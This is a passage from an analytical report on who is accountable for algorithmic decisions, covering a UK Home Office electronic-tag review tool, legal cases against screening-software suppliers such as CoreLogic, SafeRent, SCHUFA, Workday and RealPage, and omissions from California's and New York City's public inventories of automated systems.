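The harm score also set a minimum period on each device. Someone in the second-highest tier, typically a person sentenced to about six years in prison, would spend 12 months on an ankle tag and 30 months on a handheld device. The Home Office calls these periods "indicative" in its published policy, but in its training materials it told caseworkers to check that the minimum period had passed before moving anyone off an ankle tag.

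Suppose a person in that tier had kept every appointment for five months, and the caseworker thought the score exaggerated the danger. According to Privacy International, the caseworker could not change the score or shorten the period for that reason. The tool did allow for some vulnerabilities. If a caseworker recorded good evidence of one and a sufficiently senior official approved the request, the form skipped the questions about compliance. Even then, the most the tool could recommend was the handheld device.

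The software also supplied wording for the decision. One standard passage reads, "I have decided it is proportionate for X to be transitioned". The tool produced the same words for everyone it put in that category, so they are not evidence that an official weighed the facts, though the official may have. Someone who received this would reasonably think that an official had weighed the facts and written the sentence.

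Managers checked lenient decisions more strictly than severe ones. If a caseworker wanted to move someone to the handheld device, an authorizing officer had to approve the move and could send the case back. If the caseworker kept the ankle tag, the materials mention only a report with the outcome and any feedback. The department may have wanted to protect the public from mistaken moves, but it is unclear whether people mistakenly kept on ankle tags got the same review.

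### What the Home Office told people with tags

While caseworkers were using the tool, the Home Office stated in a privacy notice for people with tags that "there is no Automated Decision Making involved" in the final decision of any review. A handbook from May 2023 contained a similar assurance. Neither document mentioned the tool or the harm score.

The Home Office can defend the wording, because a caseworker completed every review and the notice referred to the "final decision". Whether the harm score was an automated decision depends on the legal test, and Privacy International relies on the SCHUFA judgment about credit scores to argue that it was. But even if the Home Office is right about the law, the notice did not tell people that software had calculated a score that set the shortest time they would wear the tag. That fact mattered most to anyone hoping to have the tag removed, and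 people who did not know about the score could not point out a mistake in it.

The Home Office carried out 1,768 quarterly reviews between May 22 and August 14, 2023, when it says it was using the tool in every case. Monitoring ended altogether in 0.9 percent of them, about 16 reviews. Privacy International cites this as evidence of poor human oversight. The low rate is consistent with poor oversight, but the law requires monitoring for most of these people, so the rate might have been just as low without the tool. A better test would compare it with the rate in similar reviews done without the tool.

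Such reviews should exist, because the Home Office says it stopped using the tool in August 2023 after finding too little evidence that it saved time. Privacy International disputes this, citing a May 2024 letter in which the department told a lawyer that staff had entered a client's details into a "support tool" during a scheduled review. But the review's date is redacted in the public version of the complaint. If the review took place before August 2023, the letter is consistent with the department's account.

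In its June 2025 bail policy, the Home Office still said that decision-makers "may have access to" such a tool. This could mean the department was using one, planned to use one or had not updated the text. A log of when staff used the tool would show which was true.

### The complaint to the regulator

Privacy International filed its complaint about both tools on August 18, 2025, and asked the regulator to stop the Home Office from processing people's data with them. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* states in its headline and opening summary that the regulator was investigating, but the rest of the article describes only the complaint. The regulator does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint. Its November 2026 reprimand over Helios was a separate matter.

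The group had earlier complained successfully about a pilot in which the Home Office put GPS ankle tags on up to 600 migrants who had arrived by unauthorized routes. The ICO (2024) issued an enforcement notice because the department had not sufficiently assessed the privacy risks. That case may help the new complaint, since the Home Office did no separate impact assessment for the tag review tool and referred to the one for IPIC instead. But the pilot involved a different group of people, and the notice did not settle whether caseworkers' reviews were meaningful.

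The UK has also loosened its rules on automated decisions since the complaint. Before the change, Privacy International argued that both tools would break the new rules too, because they use sensitive data, such as health information, without meaningful human involvement. In *Automated Discrimination*, a report for the digital rights organization Open Rights Group, Chiusi (2026) lists IPIC among the tools that the Home Office is testing or using and calls it "opaque".

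### Sorting tools the Home Office has withdrawn

The Home Office has given up two other sorting tools after legal challenges or the threat of them. One was a "streaming" tool that used nationality and other factors to rate each visa application red, amber or green, according to EIN, an immigration law information service. Privacy International reports that the department agreed in 2020 to withdraw the tool under threat of litigation. The group says the tool discriminated between nationalities, but the withdrawal does not prove that.

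An officer could still grant a visa to someone with a red rating. But if officers examined red applications more closely, they would find more problems in them, just as the benefits agency finds more fraud in group A. If the department then used the refusals to set future ratings, it would treat the results of its own extra scrutiny as evidence about the applicants. An auditor could not tell whether this had happened from a list of refusals by nationality alone, and would also need to know how many applications from each nationality received each rating and what checks officers made for each rating.

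The other tool helped the Home Office choose which couples to investigate for sham marriages. The department withdrew it after the Public Law Project, a legal charity, alleged in a pre-action letter that it involved automated profiling. The department has since replaced it with a different algorithm. In the IPIC case, the department had described the sorting of marriage referrals as broadly similar to IPIC's sorting of immigration cases, although it made the comparison to justify keeping the criteria secret.

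## Saying that the customer, not the software supplier, decides

In April 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked for her disabled son Mikhail to live with her in an apartment building in Windham, Connecticut. The building's manager, WinnResidential, checked him with CrimSAFE, CoreLogic's criminal record screening product, and turned him down. The US District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Memorandum of Decision and Order* (2023) quotes two accounts WinnResidential gave of the refusal. In a letter that never reached the family, WinnResidential cited a CoreLogic report but added that CoreLogic "did not make the decision". When Arroyo complained to a state commission, WinnResidential answered that it did not know the facts behind the criminal record findings. It said it hired a supplier to run the checks, trusted the results and based its decisions on them.

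CoreLogic built the filter and classified the records, WinnResidential set the filter to catch a record like Mikhail's, and the employee who told Arroyo about the refusal could not see what the record was. Someone who read only the letter would think the landlord had judged the case, while the answer alone would give the impression that the software had. Public agencies that buy their software, as California did with its fraud and recidivism tools, can split a decision in the same way.

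### How settings divide a decision

Suppose a supplier's software scores 1,000 rental applicants from 1 to 100 and comes with a default cut-off of 60. If 300 applicants score below 60, the software recommends refusing them at that setting. If the landlord lowers the cut-off to 50 and 180 applicants score below it, another 120 pass. The landlord can control how many applicants fail, but the supplier largely controls which ones, because its formula ranks them. If the landlord never looks at the setting, the supplier's default also determines how many fail.

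How much of the decision the customer makes also depends on what its staff can see. An employee who sees only the word "decline" has no grounds for disagreeing, but one who sees that the applicant has a single old shoplifting charge might. And if the software emails a refusal after two days unless someone cancels it, an applicant can lose the apartment without anyone at the landlord's office making a decision. A contract that makes the customer responsible for every decision doesn't show what the staff see or whether refusals go out automatically.

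### CrimSAFE

CrimSAFE searches CoreLogic's database and reports only the records that match a landlord's settings. The landlord chooses which types of offense count, how serious they must be and how far back to look, up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges. In one comparison, CoreLogic's unfiltered product found records for 14 percent of applicants, while CrimSAFE reported them for 6 percent of the same pool.

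When CoreLogic was selling the software, it described the software's role as large. In a 2015 document, it promised customers that "an accept/decline leasing decision is delivered to your staff". According to a training slide, failing to configure the crime categories would "result in high declines", which suggests that a landlord who left them unchanged would reject many people.

After a ten-day trial, the court nevertheless found in July 2023 that the landlord made the decisions. WinnResidential had chosen which records counted. It had also turned off its on-site staff's access to the details, which every new user could see by default, because executives feared that leasing commissions would sway those staff. Because of WinnResidential's choice, the on-site manager could not see the records when told to "verify the applicability of these records."

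Some evidence suggested that the decision was not entirely the customer's. A regional manager at WinnResidential testified that he believed CrimSAFE decided who qualified, but the court did not find him credible, because he remembered little and a more senior colleague contradicted him. The court gave little weight to the "decline" wording in CoreLogic's advertising because much of it was old and conflicted with later material. It also found that CoreLogic's managers told landlords what settings other customers used but did not recommend any. That finding is hard to reconcile with CoreLogic's suggestion, in its summary for a January 2019 meeting, that WinnResidential "possibly increase" its settings if it had trouble with crime. But the meeting took place almost three years after Mikhail was refused, and WinnResidential still had to make the change itself.

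CrimSAFE can also email adverse action letters, which notify applicants of a refusal or tougher terms. It sends them after a delay, during which the landlord can cancel them. The court saw the delay as time for the landlord to assess the applicant. A careful landlord would use it that way, but the letter goes out even if nobody looks at the file. WinnResidential used this feature for a while, though not at Arroyo's building.

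In February 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the housing ruling in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions*. The US Department of Justice had urged the court to set the judgment aside (*Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*). The judges held that the Fair Housing Act exempts no class of defendants, so a software supplier can be liable if it directly causes a refusal. But they found that too many of the landlord's own choices came between CoreLogic's product and the outcome in this case. The court might have ruled differently if the trial had shown that WinnResidential was a "mere conduit" for CoreLogic's policies.

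These findings followed a trial, so they are good evidence that "the customer decides" can fairly describe a supplier's product, though they don't show that the customer decided well. The record was a pending shoplifting charge, which a Pennsylvania court later reported as withdrawn. WinnResidential accepted Mikhail more than a year after refusing him, and it and the building agreed to pay $50,000 to settle the complaint against them.

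### SafeRent's score

The same supplier, now called SafeRent Solutions, faced a second lawsuit, in Massachusetts, over a different product, according to Greater Boston Legal Services' *Preliminary Approval of Settlement Granted in Ground-Breaking Discrimination Class Action* (2024). That product, the SafeRent Score, rates rental applicants. SafeRent compared each score with a threshold the landlord had set, then recommended a result such as "decline" or "accept with conditions", according to the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Order Certifying Class for Settlement Purposes* (2024).

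Here the landlord chose the threshold but, according to the applicants, could not change the score. Their law firm, Cohen Milstein, said the score did not account for housing vouchers, through which public authorities pay more than 73 percent of the rent on average. At that rate, the landlord of a $2,000 apartment would receive at least $1,460 a month from the authorities, however poor the tenant's credit. A landlord could lower the threshold for everyone, but that would not correct how voucher holders ranked against other applicants.

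According to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*, SafeRent argued that it should not be liable because it did not make the final decision, but the judge refused to dismiss the claims on that ground. The parties settled for $2.275 million, and the court gave final approval in November 2024. No court decided whether the score discriminated against anyone or who had really refused the applicants.

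For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords a score-based recommendation on a voucher holder unless civil rights experts have validated the model, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) reports that landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant does not currently have a voucher. SafeRent always had the power to set such terms, since it decides what its reports contain and what customers must confirm before they receive one.

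### SCHUFA

The German credit agency SCHUFA scores how likely people are to meet their payments and sends the scores to lenders, who grant or refuse the loans. A court in Wiesbaden asked the EU Court of Justice whether producing such a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The EU court held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that it is one if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person.

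The judges noted that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that they took this from the Wiesbaden court's description, so it is not a refusal rate measured for the case. A lender in another dispute could still show that it uses scores differently.

As a result, the lawyers Boardman and Lölfing explain, a credit agency may have to comply with Article 22 even though it never decides on a loan. This closes a gap in protection for borrowers, because the lender may not know how the agency calculated the score, and the agency could otherwise reply that it had decided nothing.

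However, the ruling makes the agency's duties depend on what its customers do. Suppose two banks each receive 100 low scores. Bank A refuses all but three of the applicants without opening their files, while Bank B studies each file and refuses 55. The agency did the same work for both, but its scores probably count as automated decisions only at Bank A.

The judges returned the case to Wiesbaden without ruling that SCHUFA had broken the law. The court there had to decide whether a German exemption permits this kind of scoring, according to the law firm Michalsons.

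### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and says he was rejected for all of them. He sued Workday instead of the employers (Chang, *Algorithm as Agent*, 2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge, according to *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

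American discrimination law covers employers and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that a supplier can be an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants. She wrote that Workday's software, as Mobley described it, was "not simply implementing in a rote way" the employers' criteria (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). This was not a finding about the software, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss must accept the plaintiff's allegations as true. She rejected Mobley's separate theory that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not adequately alleged that it finds workers for employers.

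Mobley alleged, for example, that he applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. The speed is good evidence that nobody read his application, but he could have been rejected that quickly whether the employer or Workday set the criteria. The employer might have told the software to reject anyone without a particular license, in which case Workday would have applied the customer's rule. Or a Workday model might have ranked him too low, in which case Workday would have supplied the judgment as well as the software.

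Lin also asked what would happen if a supplier knowingly sold a tool that screened out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers using it did not know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that it appeared nobody would be liable if the supplier could not be liable as an agent.

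In May 2025 she let Mobley's age discrimination claim proceed provisionally on behalf of other applicants. She rejected Workday's argument that its tools could affect applicants differently at each employer (Law and the Workplace, 2025). The court applies a lenient standard at that stage and looks more closely once the parties have exchanged evidence (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

Workday asked for that closer look on November 10, 2026. It wants the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse the wider classes that the plaintiffs propose. It argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the age group. Workday says that two companies built the three features in dispute, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. If so, some people may have applied through Workday to an employer that never used the features, and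 for them "the customer decided" would be accurate. Records showing which features were on for each job, and whether an applicant had a score before being rejected, could identify those people.

Workday has meanwhile lost some of its legal arguments. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that in June 2026 Lin held that a supplier is responsible for its own conduct under California's discrimination statute, whether or not its customers are liable. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a separate ruling on age discrimination. But no court has yet found that Workday's software rejected or discriminated against anyone.

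### RealPage and automatic acceptance

RealPage sells software that gives landlords daily rent recommendations for apartments. These can affect what tenants pay, and calling them "recommendations" implies that the landlord sets the price. The US Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging that its use of landlords' confidential data let landlords compete less and raise rents. The department also claimed that RealPage had pushed landlords to "auto-accept" the recommendations, according to RISMedia (2025). RealPage has consistently denied breaking the law.

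Suppose a landlord with 1,000 apartments lets the software apply any rent change of up to 3 percent, and 940 of the day's recommendations fall within that range. Staff look at the other 60. The landlord chose the range, or at least left it in place, but nobody considers the 940 rents one by one.

Limits inside the software can affect prices too. If the software could raise a $2,000 rent by 5 percent at a time but cut it by only 1 percent, it would need five cuts to undo one increase. A landlord who accepted every recommendation might never notice that the two limits differ.

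RealPage and the Justice Department announced a settlement in November 2025, in which RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025). The law firm Reed Smith says the automatic acceptance feature must now use limits set by the landlord, and certain limits on recommendations must be symmetric and adjustable. CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent* reports that the feature must also stay off unless a landlord chooses it. RealPage said these changes were "already made or planned", so the settlement does not establish how many landlords had used the feature or how they had set it.

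The government sued both RealPage and landlords who used its software. A judge approved the RealPage settlement in May 2026, though MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) calls the approval final in its headline and preliminary in its summary. A court also entered a final consent judgment covering one of the landlords, LivCor, according to Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026). When the RealPage settlement was announced, CRE Daily noted that it would not end separate lawsuits by state attorneys general or a class action in Tennessee.

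### What each test would decide

| Case | What the dispute turned on | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA | How strongly the lender relies on the score | Binding interpretation of the law; use of the German exemption left to the Wiesbaden court |
| Workday | Whether employers delegated a hiring function | Allegations, with group claims in dispute |
| CrimSAFE | Whether the supplier directly caused the refusal | Findings after a trial, upheld on appeal |
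| SafeRent | Whether a supplier can be liable without making the final decision | Settled, with no finding on discrimination |
| RealPage | Whether landlords set rents independently | Settled without admission |

The tests can give different results on the same facts. Suppose the staff of the landlord who kept the supplier's cut-off of 60 refused 295 of the 300 people who scored below it. Under the SCHUFA test, the score was probably the decision, because the landlord relied on it so heavily. Under the Workday test, the supplier could well be an agent, since its formula did the landlord's job of choosing whom to reject. But under the CrimSAFE test, the supplier could point out that the landlord was free to change the cut-off and accept anyone.

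Suppose the landlord writes its own rule, refusing anyone evicted in the past three years, and the software applies it automatically. The landlord still relies completely on the output, but the supplier has only looked up a record. Judging by reliance alone would put too much of the responsibility on the supplier. That test works better for a score like SCHUFA's, where the supplier makes the judgment that the customer relies on. So it makes sense to ask who set the rule before asking how closely the customer followed it. Courts cannot simply substitute one test for the other, though, because each comes from a different area of law.

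### What suppliers can see and control

Suppliers' best argument is that they cannot see or control what customers do with their products. The CrimSAFE trial largely supported the claim about control, since CoreLogic had no say in whether WinnResidential accepted an applicant, and the landlord could change its settings at any time without asking. A company like Workday, with more than 11,500 customers, could hardly supervise every hiring manager. A supplier held responsible for every bad decision might also withhold information that its customers may lawfully use. The appeal court made a related point when it refused to hold CoreLogic liable for supplying records that federal law allowed it to report.

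The argument that the customer decides is weaker when the supplier can see what the customer does with the results. CoreLogic's CrimSAFE software had a menu where staff could record whether they had accepted or declined an applicant, and CoreLogic met WinnResidential's executives every quarter to review the screening data. In 2018 the software found disqualifying records in 762 searches, covering 2.2 percent of applicants. If staff had filled in the menu each time, CoreLogic could have counted how many of those applicants WinnResidential accepted anyway, but the trial court's findings include no such count. A few hundred acceptances would have strongly supported CoreLogic's claim that the landlord decides, while a number near zero would have suggested that a match usually led to rejection.

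Suppliers may also have evidence that nobody else can get. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that in May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to give the plaintiffs its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data and attorney-client privilege protected it. An employer that relied only on Workday's testing would have no results to give them either.

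## Leaving systems out of public inventories

The tenants and job applicants who sued software suppliers knew, or could guess, that software had screened them, but people who deal with a government agency often can't tell. A public inventory, an official list of the automated systems that a government or organization uses, should let them find out.

To create a public inventory of AI systems, lawmakers define which systems count and which bodies have to report them. A central office then surveys those bodies, and each one decides whether it has anything to report. The central office may check the answers before it publishes the list. A system can be left out at any of these steps, and readers of the finished list can't tell whether a body missing from it uses no such systems or failed to report them.

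### How California's law works

California's inventory comes from *Assembly Bill No. 302* (California Legislature, 2023), which covers software based on machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation. A system is high-risk if an agency uses it "to assist or replace human discretionary decisions" with serious effects on people, for example in housing, employment, health care or criminal justice. Because the test includes systems that only assist, an agency can't avoid it just by pointing out that a person makes the decision.

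The law then excludes several kinds of software, including any "calculator, database, dataset, or other compilation of data". Excluding a list of names and addresses is sensible, but an agency could also claim the exclusion for a database of risk scores. Robodebt might also have stayed off California's list, because it divided a yearly income by 26, which a calculator can do. Lawmakers later added a definition of artificial intelligence in California Government Code *Section 11546.45.5* (2024), but the original act did not define "data analytics", the vaguest of the four terms.

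The law exempts some public bodies from reporting, including the University of California, the courts, the Legislature and many appointed boards. CalMatters, a nonprofit news site, points out that local governments and school districts are also exempt, although local police and teachers use AI. The State Compensation Insurance Fund, which sells employers insurance for workplace injuries, received an exception in the 2026 survey by citing a clause that exempts it from the whole chapter of the code that contains the law.

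The other agencies have to apply the definition themselves. The California Department of Technology's guidance for them, *High-Risk Automated Decision Systems Data Collection*, gives three examples of high-risk systems: one that recommends whether to approve benefits, one that ranks job applicants and one that identifies suspects. In each example, staff "rely" on the output, but a system can meet the law's definition if its output only assists them. An agency whose staff treat a score as one factor among several could conclude from these examples that its own system is different. The department tells agencies that need help interpreting the law to ask their own lawyers.

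The technology department has little independent knowledge of which systems agencies use. Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that even if an agency has a contract for a system, "we don't know how or if they're using it".

An inventory can also exist without the public seeing it. In late 2023 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a separate inventory of high-risk generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The technology department refused to give CalMatters a copy, and a state security official said releasing it would be an unnecessary security risk.

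### From no systems to six

The California Department of Technology asked 204 agencies about high-risk systems for the list it published in January 2025. None of the 198 that replied reported one. In the same document, the department gave fraud detection as an example of what automated decision systems do well, although the state's employment department had used software to detect fraud in 2020.

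Two researchers, Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, requested the data behind the empty list. In CalMatters' *Why California’s AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026), they describe receiving a single spreadsheet with "no" for every agency in a column headed "Is ADS used" (ADS stands for automated decision system). The spreadsheet gave no reasons for the answers, so nobody could tell which agencies had looked carefully.

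The answer was already hard to believe because legislative staff had estimated that assessing the state's high-risk algorithms under another bill would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to CalMatters. Porat said he could not fully explain the discrepancy, but suggested that agencies might be considering systems for the future.

Lawmakers nevertheless used the empty list. They had wanted to know what agencies were using before regulating it further, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 719 (Cabaldon)*, a January 2026 analysis. The analysis repeated the finding of zero and quoted the bill's author, who called for oversight because of the "imminent adoption" of high-risk systems. But prisons were already using one such system, COMPAS.

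The bill would have extended the inventory until 2032. Lawmakers later replaced its contents, and it became law in June 2026 as a measure on remote access to connected vehicles, according to CalMatters' *SB 719* (2026). The duty to report ends on January 1, 2029, unless another law extends it.

The next list appeared in June 2026. The California Department of Technology surveyed 182 agencies, fewer than before, mostly because it now counted California State University as one agency instead of 24. Of the 175 that responded, four reported high-risk systems. Six systems were in use: three in prisons and parole, two that check students for cheating, and one that looks for unemployment fraud. The list also includes the cannabis regulator's unfinished packaging tool and a university's abandoned trial of a language model for screening job applicants.

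The technology department's account of its method makes it hard to accept its claim that closer questioning of agencies produced the longer list. It interviewed only agencies that had reported a high-risk system. Ten agencies reported 15 systems, and by the end only eight systems at four agencies remained, so the questioning seems to have shortened the list. Some agencies may have added systems through a supplementary survey after speaking to the department, but the department hasn't identified any. Press coverage of the empty list may have had more effect, though there is no direct evidence for that either.

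The other 165 agencies that responded answered "no" and were not interviewed about that answer. Checking only the agencies that answered "yes" can remove a traffic study listed by mistake, but it can't uncover an unlisted risk score.

Copeland and Glaberson believe two systems are still missing. One is the Uniformity Assessment System, which they say has led to cuts in home care for disabled Californians. The other is a model that predicts risk among patients in Medi-Cal, the state's health program for people with low incomes. The two researchers argue for much stronger limits on such systems, and no public body has ruled on whether either system meets the definition. Still, predicting patients' risk sounds like statistical modeling, so the agency responsible should at least explain why it left the model out.

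Some of the AI tools missing from the list don't belong on it. KPBS notes that the list omits Poppy, an assistant that helps state employees draft documents and research policy. If staff use Poppy only for those tasks, it doesn't produce a score or recommendation about a person, and leaving it out is correct.

### The question about immediate decisions

The technology department used four questions to check the systems agencies had reported. It asked whether the agency had turned on the decision features, whether the system materially affected people, and which areas of their lives it affected. It also asked whether the system produced a simple output "used for immediate decision making", or a more complex one that was part of "a more comprehensive review process" before anyone acted.

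The question about immediate decisions has a legitimate purpose, because the law covers only "simplified output", such as a score, and not a long case history that a counselor reads in full. But the question combines how simple the output is with how soon someone acts on it. California's parole software fits neither answer, because its output is very simple (one of five recommended levels of response to a violation) but an agent still reviews it.

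A score that officials consider over a month-long review can still assist their decision, because the law doesn't require the decision to be immediate.

The technology department doesn't seem to have excluded systems just because people review the output. Its list includes Turnitin, which California State University uses to detect AI-written work, even though the university reported that staff review every flagged essay before any disciplinary action. The risk is that, in future surveys, an agency could read the published question and conclude that it can keep a system off the list by describing it as part of a wider review.

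### The entries that agencies withdrew

Six agencies reported seven systems as high-risk and then withdrew them. The technology department agreed each time.

| System and agency | Reason for withdrawal | Is the reason sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic Mobility Insights, Caltrans | Informs transportation research, not decisions about individuals | Yes |
| Vulnerable Roadside Users, Caltrans | Same | Yes |
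| SentinelOne, Institute for Regenerative Medicine | Monitors cybersecurity | Yes |
| Avigilon Control Center, California Science Center | The agency has disabled the decision features | Yes, while they stay off |
| Legislative Bill Analysis, Department of Finance | Does not materially affect any person | Probably |
| Funding Portal, Health Care Access and Information | Does not use AI, modeling or analytics to determine eligibility | Probably, under this law |
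| Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling, Department of Rehabilitation | Only compiles data | Unclear |

Most of these withdrawals look right. A list that included every cybersecurity program would be less useful to someone who wants to know how the state makes decisions about people. The Science Center's reason holds only while those features are off, so the agency would need to report the system if it turned them on.

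The funding portal's agency says that the portal doesn't use any of the technologies in the definition to determine eligibility. If that's true, the law doesn't cover the portal. But the agency's statement doesn't rule out that the software rejects applicants by following a written rule. The agency also says that the portal has no material effect on any person, but doesn't explain who applies for the money or what happens to an application.

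The Department of Rehabilitation's withdrawal is the hardest to assess, because the system's name includes "modeling", and the law explicitly covers statistical modeling. The exclusion for compilations of data fits if the system adds up last year's cases for a report, but not if it flags clients who seem likely to drop out of a program and staff use the flags to decide whom to help, even though the flags come from compiled data. A description of the system's output would settle this, but the published reason doesn't include one.

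Caltrans, the state's transportation department, wrote that its traffic tool does not "replace or substantially assist" human decisions. The word "substantially" is not in the law, but the technology department published the sentence without correcting it. The added word makes no difference for traffic research, but an agency that uses risk scores could adopt the same wording to claim an exemption that the law doesn't give it.

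### What the entry for a prison risk score reveals

In its entry for the California Static Risk Assessment, the prison department says that a score of 5 bars people from the community reentry programs and that staff can't change an automated score. Yet it calls the system a "validated risk assessment tool", which sounds like something staff consult before they decide.

Men who are barred from the program lose the chance to serve the end of their sentences in the community instead of in prison. Participants can enter up to 32 months before their earliest possible release, according to the California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation's *Male Community Reentry Program*. The department also cites a Stanford University evaluation in which rearrests were 8 percentage points lower than in a control group after seven months of participation. A committee can consider a man with a score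 of 4, but he needs its approval and must meet other criteria.

*Section 3078.3* of the California Code of Regulations shows how strictly the score binds that committee. In the September 2024 version, officials review violent felony convictions case by case for the men's program, but they must exclude anyone with a score of 5. A man with a violent felony conviction and a score of 4 can therefore get individual consideration, while a man with a score of 5 is excluded even if he has no such conviction.

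Officials wrote the rule excluding people at high risk of violence, and it may be good policy. But they let the software determine whom the rule excludes.

The inventory entry omits some uses of the score. Under the same regulation, the department must also exclude people from its Alternative Custody Program if the tool rates them at high risk of committing a violent offense, but the entry doesn't mention that program. A separate entry, for the parole software, shows that the score is also used in recommending how to respond to a parole violation and whether to discharge someone from parole. A reader has to combine two entries and a regulation to learn that a mistake in a county's report of someone's criminal history can affect that person from prison until the end of parole.

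According to the prison department's entry for COMPAS, the tool has a similar label but leaves staff more room to disagree. COMPAS turns a 74-question interview into a rehabilitation plan, and a high score for substance abuse "triggers a referral" to treatment. Counselors can override COMPAS if they think a score doesn't reflect the person's situation. For a prisoner who thinks a score is wrong, staff's greater freedom to disagree matters more than whether the state calls both tools "assessments".

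The prison department reported neither tool in 2024. The law covers "discretionary" decisions and also systems that replace discretion, so the department would have had only a weak argument that the static risk score was exempt because a mandatory exclusion leaves staff no discretion. There is no evidence that the department reasoned this way, but if the state accepted the argument, the systems with the most power over people would be the easiest to leave out.

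### The unemployment fraud tool

The Employment Development Department's entry describes software from Thomson Reuters that sorts unemployment claims into high, medium and low risk. According to the entry, the software helps staff decide when to ask a claimant for more information, its output is one of many factors, and people review all of it.

A consultant reviewed nearly 10 million claims and flagged 1.1 million as potentially fraudulent, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises California lawmakers. In December 2020 the department stopped payments on those claims without warning, and people had to prove their identity to get their payments back. It later confirmed 600,000 of the claims, about 55 percent, as legitimate. Those claimants went several weeks without benefits. News reports often use the 600,000 figure, which leaves out the other 500,000 claims that the department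 froze.

CalMatters reports that the fraud scores came from Thomson Reuters tools. The employment department also told the California State Auditor that it had contracted with the company that month to review its data.

The software in the 2026 inventory may work differently, and the department may now ask for documents before it stops a payment. But the department's statement that people review all output doesn't establish this, because the review could happen after payments have stopped. AB 302 requires agencies to describe the decision, the data and any safeguards, but not the order of the steps.

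Before the 2026 list appeared, the employment department refused to tell CalMatters whether it still used the algorithm, because it did not want to help criminals. Its entry on the list now gives the supplier's name, the risk levels and the categories of personal data involved. This suggests that an agency can disclose that a system exists even when it has good reasons to hide how it detects fraud.

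### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 relies on employers to disclose their use of automated hiring tools. Since July 2023, employers that use these tools to choose among job candidates have had to get a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, post the results publicly, and include a notice with the job listing. The audit compares how often the tool selects people from each group. For example, if it selects 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75.

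In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13, less than 5 percent in each case. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used a tool it covers, and others may have decided that it didn't cover theirs. Employers have "unfettered discretion" to make that judgment, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). Nobody can calculate a compliance rate from the 18 audits without knowing how many employers use covered tools.

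Later counts have the same limitation. Gerchick et al. (2025) searched for every public audit under the law and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, by early November 2024. That is a small number for such a large city, but it could reflect few tools in use, narrow readings of the law or noncompliance.

The New York State Comptroller audited how New York City enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. In the audit, published in December 2025, the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits, according to a comptroller's newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

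A technology vendor's article, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, gives figures from the audit. Among 32 companies, the city had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17. The city received only two complaints in two years, and only three of the auditors' 12 test calls went to the right place. The low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were complying, because applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about, and those who do know may not reach anyone who can help. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations.

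The city has a similar problem with its own software. City & State (2026) reports that the comptroller criticized the city for relying on agencies to report which AI tools they use. The city replied that its March 2026 report had listed a record number of algorithmic tools. That number may have risen because agencies disclosed more or because they bought more software, and it doesn't show how many tools are missing. According to Smart Cities Dive, the comptroller found in August 2026 that the city had only partly carried out each of the three recommendations from a 2023 audit and had not finished its requirements for approving AI tools.

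### Why agencies leave systems out

Many omissions in California probably have innocent causes. The withdrawn entries are the best evidence of confusion, because an agency that wanted to hide its systems would be unlikely to report cybersecurity software as high-risk. It is also unclear who has to report. CalMatters wrote that Covered California, the state's health insurance marketplace, did not have to report, but the technology department lists it among the agencies that must.

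The people who answer the survey may also know too little to answer it accurately. California gives the task mainly to information officers, who know what software their agency runs but may not know that a prison regulation imposes a ban based on one score. AB 302 itself provided no money for the work, and the technology department has no independent record of how agencies use their software.

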